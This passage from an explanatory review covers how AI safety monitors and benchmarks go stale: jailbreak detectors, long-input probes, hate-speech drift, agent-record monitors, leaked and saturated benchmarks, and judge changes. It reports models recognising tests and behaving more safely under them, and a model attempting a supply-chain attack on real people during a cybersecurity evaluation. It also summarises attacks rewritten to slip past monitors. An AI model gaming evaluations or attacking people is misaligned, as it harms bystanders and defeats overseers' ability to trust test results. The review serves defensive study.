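At a 1% false-alarm rate, this detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, fewer than the self-labelling detector did. But on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector.

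The second detector needs the chatbot's answer first, so it is better suited to finding new kinds of jailbreak than to blocking them. Analysts could then add confirmed examples to the first detector's training data, which would correct the labels that self-labelling gets wrong.

### Short training examples and very long inputs

People also bring new kinds of material to a chatbot, such as an entire codebase. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products.

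A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is −0.9994, close to the −1 it would be without the request, so the probe misses it. The highest single score is 5 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum instead of the average still flags the request.

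However, the maximum produces more false alarms as inputs get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, independently of the others, a 1,000-token input has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token input has a 59% chance. Searches of large face databases produce false positives for the same reason.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of one stray high score, but a harmful passage still stands out.

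| How the probe combines token scores | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long inputs worked as well as the new design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The long inputs were artificial, with a request placed before, after or within related code, so results might differ on real long conversations.

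### Handing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The probe passes inputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and one such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and the margins of uncertainty overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

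The arrangement helps only if the probe is uncertain when it is wrong, since its confident mistakes never reach the language model. The language model can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used OpenAI's o3 to score prompts with a limit on its output, including its hidden reasoning. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3 returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, and the software recorded a default score instead. Operators should count empty answers as failures.

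Two shifts remained unsolved in the Gemini study. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of requests that another language model had rewritten to get past monitors. Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten requests. The probe missed fewer already published jailbreaks than Flash, 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

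### Words that gain a hateful meaning

Ordinary changes in language also make monitors outdated, which is another case of concept drift. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled 19 English words that have both a literal and a derogatory sense, such as "snowflake", which became a political insult but still means a flake of snow. A filter that lists "snowflake" flags harmless weather reports, but removing the word lets the insult through.

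Yearly scores can exaggerate the effect of change over time on detectors. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hateful posts caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and most of the other models also declined.

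Most of GPT-4o's decline probably came from a change in the mix of posts. The share of hateful posts fell from about half to 30%, judging by the scores of one small model that labeled nearly every post harmless. As in the citizenship checks, when true cases are rarer, a larger share of flags are false, so F1 falls even if the detector's error rates stay the same. With its error rates on the 2017 posts, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.64 on the 2022 posts, so the change in mix accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop.

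In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of vocabulary by using 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used an established word or a new one with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o changed its label in 9%, and Google's Perspective API, a service for detecting toxic comments, in 3%. Some of these changes may have corrected a wrong label, but a detector that processed the new words correctly would have given both sentences the same label.

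In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. They tested a detector trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023. Its yearly F1 averaged 0.87 for 2020–2022 but only 0.60 for 2013–2015, a gap of 0.27. A detector trained on tweets from all ten years scored 0.85 and 0.69 for the same periods. The early tweets were harder even for this detector, by 0.16, so drift could explain only about 0.11 of the first detector's gap.

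The Persian test trained a detector on newer text and tested it on older text, but a deployed detector has to handle text newer than its training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models lose more performance when they are trained on older text and tested on newer text than the other way round. The paper studied general web text, but if its result also holds for hate speech, the Persian test understates the loss in real use.

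A monitor can look up what a new expression currently means instead of being retrained. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) reports that small language models with a search tool detected toxic new Chinese expressions better than much larger models without one. Searching replaces a stored reference with a fresh one, but people may start using a coded insult before any web page explains it.

### Other languages and agent tasks

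A monitor may work in a language it was never trained on. *CREST* (2025) reports that its larger model outperformed the other monitors in its comparison on French, Italian and Portuguese, although its training data included none of the three. These languages are closely related to Spanish and have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence about less common languages.

Poor results in another language may also come from flaws in the test. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) considers three explanations: the model is less capable in that language, the test prompts are badly translated, or a concept doesn't carry over into that language. The paper studied chatbots' own safety behaviour, but anyone testing a separate monitor with translated prompts has the same problem.

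Monitors' scores fall much further when they move from chat to agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small model trained to flag unsafe prompts and answers. Its F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.86 on chat tests but only 0.10 on records of agents' actions. A larger version, with 4 billion weights, scored 0.08 on the agent records.

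The small model's confidence also became unreliable. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was at most 9 percentage points on chat but 49 on agent records. A system that consults a language model only when the monitor is uncertain would therefore work badly on these records.

The loss has two plausible explanations. One is that many such monitors were trained on short conversations and never on long records of tool use, as *AgentDoG* (2026) points out. The other is that "unsafe" means something different for an agent, which can break a rule without producing any offensive text. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of attacks hidden in an agent's tasks, with similar false-alarm rates. The paper attributes the difference to categories of harmful content that only partly cover an agent's violations.

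Pham and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and agent records, then training the small model on all these versions. It reached an F1 of 0.66 on agent records, about the same as GPT-5.2, with almost no loss on chat. The rewriting also introduced new kinds of agent failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the format alone.

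### What an operator can see without labels

An operator usually doesn't know which inputs were harmful and has to rely on indirect signals. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals under two kinds of change. In the first, a detector trained on earlier comments from one collection was applied to later comments from the same collection. In the second, a detector trained on ordinary toxic comments was applied to DynaHate, a dataset people wrote to fool detectors.

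| Signal | Needs labels | Later comments | DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in letter patterns, from 0 to 1 | No | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Change in average uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1 | No | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Change in average predicted toxicity | No | −0.1 points | +14.1 points |
| Change in attacks on identity groups | Yes | +3.3 points | Not available |
| Change in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | +1.2 points | +13.1 points |

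Under gradual drift, the detector missed more toxic comments, but its uncertainty and predictions hardly changed. Both changed sharply under the abrupt shift, though predicted toxicity rose partly because DynaHate had a larger share of toxic comments. The letter-pattern signal stayed below its alarm threshold of 0.30 in both cases.

After each change, Xin and colleagues updated the detector with 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly because the detector was likely to get them wrong. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 85% to 88% on the later comments and from 71% to 85% on DynaHate. Its F1 on DynaHate hardly changed, because it also flagged many harmless comments.

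Leong tested an alarm that compares the scores of the latest 100 or 200 inputs with those of an earlier group. For every possible score, the alarm calculates the share of each group that falls below it, and it sounds if the largest difference between the two shares is too big. The alarm worked in 87% of trials after a sudden switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is the easiest kind of change to detect. With a window of 100, it took about 40 inputs on average to sound. On a more varied mix of harmless traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until the operator recalibrated it.

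Such an alarm is of little use against rare jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector goes from catching all of them to catching none, only 0.1% of the scores change. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a way to handle new kinds of attack that appear suddenly. It monitors the attacks' internal representations and alerts the operator when they stop matching any known source. The operator can then enrol the new source, as a border agency enrols a new traveller.

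Deliberate adaptation is harder to detect because the attacker aims for a score that looks normal. Disagreement between two monitors can reveal an attack aimed at only one of them. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until another classifier scored them as safe. When the attack targeted two related classifiers together, 11 of 20 prompts got past both. Piet and colleagues' second detector is harder to evade this way because a successful jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer. The detector still depends on software that recognises such answers.

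Labelling a random sample of traffic won't reveal gradual drift in jailbreaks either. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector misses 5% of them, one prompt in 20,000 is a missed jailbreak, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 random prompts would most likely find none. Reviewers will find more by checking prompts that two monitors disagree on, prompts that score just below the threshold, and prompts that led to a harmful answer after the detector passed them.

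## Safety evaluations built on fixed examples

Developers usually test a language model's safety with benchmarks before release. A safety benchmark is a stored set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so it is reference data, like a monitor's labelled examples. Most of the prompts are harmful requests, and the score is typically the share that the model refuses or answers safely. A developer can reuse the same prompts on every new model for years, but the score can stop reflecting how safely the models behave in use.

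| What changes | Likely effect on the score | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompts leak into training data | Rises, even if the model is no safer on other prompts | Compare with unpublished prompts of the same kind |
| Most models reach the top score | Stops separating better models from worse ones | Look at the gaps between the best models |
| New harms and laws appear | None, because no prompt covers them | Compare the test's categories with current laws and incidents |
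| Models recognise the test | Often rises | Compare with behaviour in real use |
| The setup around the prompts shifts | Rises or falls | Run the test again on an unchanged model |

If a new model refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful prompts and its predecessor refused 92%, the new model may be safer. The rate may also be higher because the new model was trained on the prompts or recognised the test.

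### Leaked prompts and top scores

Benchmark developers normally publish their prompts so that others can repeat the test. AI companies then collect web text for training and may pick up the prompts. A model can learn to refuse those particular requests without learning to refuse similar ones. It might, for example, refuse 99% of 500 published prompts but only 85% of 500 unpublished prompts on the same topics. The 85% figure is the better guide to how often it will refuse such requests from users.

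A developer interviewed in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone. That is probably too strict, since one web page is a tiny part of a model's training data. Leakage of prompts into training data is hard to measure because few companies publish what they train on. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) calls such leakage "increasingly plausible" for public safety tests but doesn't measure it.

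A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart. Deniz and colleagues report average scores of at least 99% on widely used safety tests in one collection and 97.5% in another. If two models refuse 99% and 98% of 500 prompts, they differ by five prompts, which could easily be chance.

A benchmark's age is a poor guide to whether it is saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks that found 29 of them highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. With only 60 benchmarks, chance could produce that gap. A test's scores are therefore a better basis than its age for deciding when to replace it.

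### New harms and refreshed prompts

A benchmark can't measure a harm that its developers left out. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) updated a 2024 benchmark that sorted the risks named in government and company policies into 314 categories. Its software searched 16 sources of laws and AI policies for harms that a prompt could test. It assigned each harm to an existing category or proposed a new category for people to review.

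The update added 21 categories, based on 31 policy clauses from seven jurisdictions. The new categories include stealing a model's weights, cyberattacks that an AI carries out on its own, and using synthetic media to manipulate elections. A model could get a perfect score on the 2024 version without being asked to help steal a model's weights. The update still misses any harm that governments haven't written about yet.

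The researchers also replaced the old prompts. One language model wrote new ones in the style of randomly chosen people, and a second criticised the drafts. Half of the prompts used in the evaluation began with an appeal to authority, a common trick for getting past a model's refusals. The model that wrote the prompts also scored the answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. On English prompts, 14 models scored 0.06 lower on average with the new prompts than with the old ones. The table shows eight of these models.

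| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Naphade and colleagues gave both sets of prompts to the same models rather than testing one set at two dates, so these figures don't show that the old prompts became easier over time. The new prompts might have been harder by the same margin in 2024. They also include the new categories, but these supply only 42 of the 670 English prompts. Even if DeepSeek V3.2 had complied with all 42, they would have lowered its score by only about 0.04, so most of its drop comes from the old categories.

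To look for leakage, researchers could write fresh prompts with the 2024 method and compare models' results on these with their results on the published ones. Kimi K2 would be an interesting case because, among the 12 models that answered for themselves, it came second with the old prompts and seventh with the new ones. It may have learned the old prompts, or it may perform badly on the new style. Its result also doesn't fit the researchers' description of the largest drops as concentrated among the most compliant models.

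The two perfect scores came from the companies' filters, which blocked every prompt before GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 could answer. The benchmark counted each block as a refusal. A customer who buys the whole service benefits from the filter, but the score doesn't measure how the model would respond to a harmful prompt that got through.

A filter that blocked every request would also score 1.00, and Naphade and colleagues didn't test harmless requests. These filters may well block too much. They stopped every prompt asking for advice in heavily regulated industries, while 11 of the other 12 models mostly answered and so scored 0.42 or less. A company can also change its filter without renaming the model, so the same test could give a different result a month later.

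### Model rankings on new test items

New prompts may lower every model's score without changing which models are safest. Deniz and colleagues tested whether rankings stay the same by comparing 24 models' results on existing benchmarks with their results on new test items. For the safety items, their software retrieved records of real AI incidents, and a language model wrote harmful requests based on them. Three small models responded to these requests, and the software used their responses to focus on topics where models disagreed. The final selection favoured prompts that about half of a larger group of models handled safely, because a prompt that every model refuses can't show which models are safer.

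Models' rankings on the existing overall safety score and on the new items were almost uncorrelated. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.016, so about 49% of pairs kept their order. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, scored at least 93% on the existing tests but handled fewer than 70% of the new prompts safely.

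Most of this disagreement came from how the existing benchmark calculated its score, not from the age of its prompts. The score averaged nine tests, of which seven measured whether a model refused harmful requests and two checked its answers for harmful language. Models that did well on the new prompts tended to do well on the seven refusal tests and badly on the other two, so the results cancelled out in the average. With the refusal tests alone, tau was 0.670, meaning about 84% of model pairs ranked in the same order as on the new prompts, so the old refusal prompts were still a fairly good guide to which models were safer.

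Deniz and colleagues argue that this kind of averaging is a problem for safety leaderboards in general. Their check on a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, gives that claim little support. Across ten models, HELM's overall average agreed slightly better with the new ranking (0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (0.511).

Rankings on other subjects varied in stability. Among the 14 models with full results in the article, about 88% of pairs of models kept their order on factual questions, 80% on harmless requests that sound harmful, and 64% on privacy. Privacy results depended heavily on the type of request. On average, models leaked personal details in response to 94% of requests to paraphrase a confidential record but only 15% of requests written as database queries. A new mix of requests could therefore change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

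The researchers also generated the safety items three times from scratch, and on average 97% of model pairs kept their order from one version to another. This is good evidence that a refreshed test can replace an earlier one for ranking models. However, all three versions came from the same software and sources at about the same time, so a version made two years later might agree less well. The scores are harder to interpret than the rankings because the selection favoured prompts on which models disagree. A score of 52% therefore doesn't mean that a model mishandles half the harmful requests it gets from users.

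### The date in the system prompt

A test can change even if the model and the prompts stay the same. Many open models come with a chat template, code that places hidden instructions (the system prompt) before the user's message and often inserts the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measures the effect of changing only that date.

Six models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, answered 96 questions from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, programming and following instructions. Each model repeated each test with nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but changed the total score by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. On a 96-question test, 6.6% is about six answers. If four become wrong and two become right, the score falls by two questions, or 2.1 points.

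Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers. Changing the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together, had about the same effect, but an engineer chooses the batch size, whereas the date changes daily without anyone deciding to change it. None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixed the date by default, and none of 16 published papers that used models with such templates reported it.

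Changing the date usually has little effect on total scores. Compared with the baseline date, no date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy, although a test of 96 questions could miss a small loss. The largest gap between two dates was 24 points, for gpt-oss-20B on following instructions. The date matters more to people who study individual answers. A developer who retests ten unsafe answers after an update and finds that only eight are still unsafe may be seeing the effect of the date rather than the update.

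Zahran and colleagues also retested 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. On each of eight other dates, 68% to 85% of them still worked. More than half failed on at least one of those dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. One failed retest is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed the weakness. These results don't show that the model was safer on the other dates, because the researchers left out jailbreaks that failed on 26 April but might have worked on another date.

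The models reproduced their answers exactly when the date and all other settings were fixed. But the fixed date becomes another stored reference, since users will get the current date. Testers could use one fixed date to compare models and a few other dates to see how much the results vary.

When a company hosts the model, outsiders can't hold everything constant. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on commercial models every day, for less than $50 a run. A trial in July 2026 suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. A safety score from launch day may therefore describe a model that customers no longer get. But with so few tasks, chance variation in a few answers can change the ranking of closely matched models, and the top three often swapped places in August.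 Several runs on the same day would show how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

According to research cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), advanced models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Monitoring models in use may not make up for weaker tests, because monitoring is getting harder too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports signs from pre-release tests that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them.

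A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped its behaviour, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

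That estimate is necessary for interpreting a reused test. If a model recognises a share a of the test prompts,

test score = a × (safe share when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (safe share when it doesn't)

Suppose a model answers 99% of harmful requests safely when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 30% of the prompts as tests, it scores 92.7%. A successor that behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them scores 98.1%. Developers would see an improvement of more than five points, although users would get safe answers no more often than before. New prompts may not help, because a model can recognise an artificial situation even if the wording is new.

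Recognizing a test seems to raise a model's safety score more often than it lowers it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test recognition changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

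A test may also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model believes nothing is at stake and so takes less care. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 open models, 24 of which recognised tests better than chance. It describes the safety measured under test conditions as an optimistic upper bound, yet outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers presented requests as hypothetical. Hypothetical framing is also an old jailbreak technique, so this result may have little to do with recognising tests.

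During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think everything is simulated. Safe behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

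### Judges and grading criteria

Most safety benchmarks now rely on another language model, called a judge, to decide whether each answer is safe. If testers replace the judge, scores can change even though the answers haven't. When Deniz and colleagues looked into why Gemma-3-27B did worse on their safety items than a much smaller Gemma model, they found that the larger model often gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. A judge that looks for signs of refusal might pass such an answer, while a stricter one would fail it.

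Switching between two judges moved no model in the safety comparison by more than two places in the ranking, but Deniz and colleagues caution that the scores depend on the judge. A company that promises to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests might therefore pass with one judge and fail with another.

Naphade and colleagues avoided one such error by using the same judge for the old and new prompts. If they had compared their results with scores published in 2024, part of the 0.06 difference could have come from the change of judge. However, they kept the 2024 grading instructions for all 314 old categories. When a new law fits an old category, their software adds the law to that category without updating the grading instructions, so the benchmark can list a current law but grade answers by an older standard.

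Testers can detect a change in the judge by keeping a few hundred human-labelled answers and scoring them again with every new judge. If the old judge rates 90% of them safe and the new one 84%, about six points of any fall in a model's score probably come from the judge. This correction is approximate because newer models write different answers from those in the labelled set.

People's labels also go out of date. Li and colleagues interviewed the developer of a mental health benchmark, who found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He held group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach enough agreement, and the resulting labels record what those experts thought at the time. Another developer expected people's idea of safety to change as they use AI more. Testers could check whether the standard has changed by asking new raters to relabel a sample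 of old answers every year or two.

### Why developers seldom update their benchmarks

Li and colleagues spoke to five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one updated his benchmark regularly, and he estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of reward. One had meant to maintain the benchmark but lost the incentive because nobody could say whether anyone was using it.

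The developers who worked in industry said that they evaluated safety with internal tests instead of published benchmarks, and that they kept adapting those tests using user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). If this is common, companies keep the up-to-date tests private and outsiders mainly see tests that nobody maintains.

Five interviews can't show how common it is for developers not to maintain their benchmarks. The researchers recruited mostly through their own professional contacts and social media. Even in a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with anything from 28% to 99% of all developers not maintaining theirs. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons. If the developers wanted to appear competent, they would more likely have exaggerated their maintenance than hidden it.

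There are also no agreed rules for retiring a benchmark. Software developers mark old versions of their code as deprecated to warn others to stop using them, but benchmark developers have no similar system. Li and colleagues want universities and companies to agree on when to update or withdraw a test, for example when it is saturated, when the meaning of a harm has changed, or when real users' requests no longer resemble its prompts.

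### Keeping a fixed core while refreshing the rest

If testers replace all the prompts every year, they can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the test. A fixed set allows comparison over time and can reveal that a company has changed a hosted model. But its prompts may leak, and they never cover new harms. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend combining new tests that resist leakage with repeated measurements of a fixed group of model versions.

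To connect the old and new prompts, testers can give both sets to both models, as in this invented example.

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's model | 92% | 80% |
| This year's model | 97% | 88% |

This year's model scores eight points higher than last year's on the new prompts and five points higher on the old ones, perhaps because it had less room to improve on the old ones. Comparing last year's published score of 92% with this year's 88% would wrongly suggest that safety had declined, because the two scores come from different prompts. A larger gain on the old prompts than on the new ones would suggest that the old ones had leaked.

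This method works only if last year's model is still available and unchanged. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but companies can alter or withdraw the models they host. Subtracting the average difference from every old score is a poor substitute. In the *AIR-BENCH Live* comparison, where the average difference was 0.06, this would give DeepSeek V3.2 a score 0.14 too high and Llama 3.3 70B a score 0.09 too low.

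One workable design combines a private set of prompts that never changes with a public set that testers replace every year. They run the private set on every model with the same judge, date and settings, and run each old public set for one more round alongside its replacement. The *SSP-Bench* method could generate the public set, since regenerated versions of the benchmark ranked models almost identically. *AIR-BENCH Live* already keeps its old categories while replacing the prompts, and its 2024 prompts could remain a fixed comparison, though not a private one.

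Keeping the core private is difficult with hosted models, because testers have to send the prompts to the company whose model they are testing and would need it to agree not to store them. A larger core gives more precise scores. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points with 100 prompts and about two with 1,000. Simple questions are cheap enough for a large core, but tests in which models carry out long tasks can be expensive. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a set of nine such benchmarks that cost $40,000 to run once on nine models.

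If scores rise on the fixed core but not on the refreshed prompts, the core has probably leaked or become recognisable. If scores rise on both, the models may have become safer, or better at recognising tests of any kind. To find out which, testers would have to compare the scores with how the models respond to harmful requests from real users.
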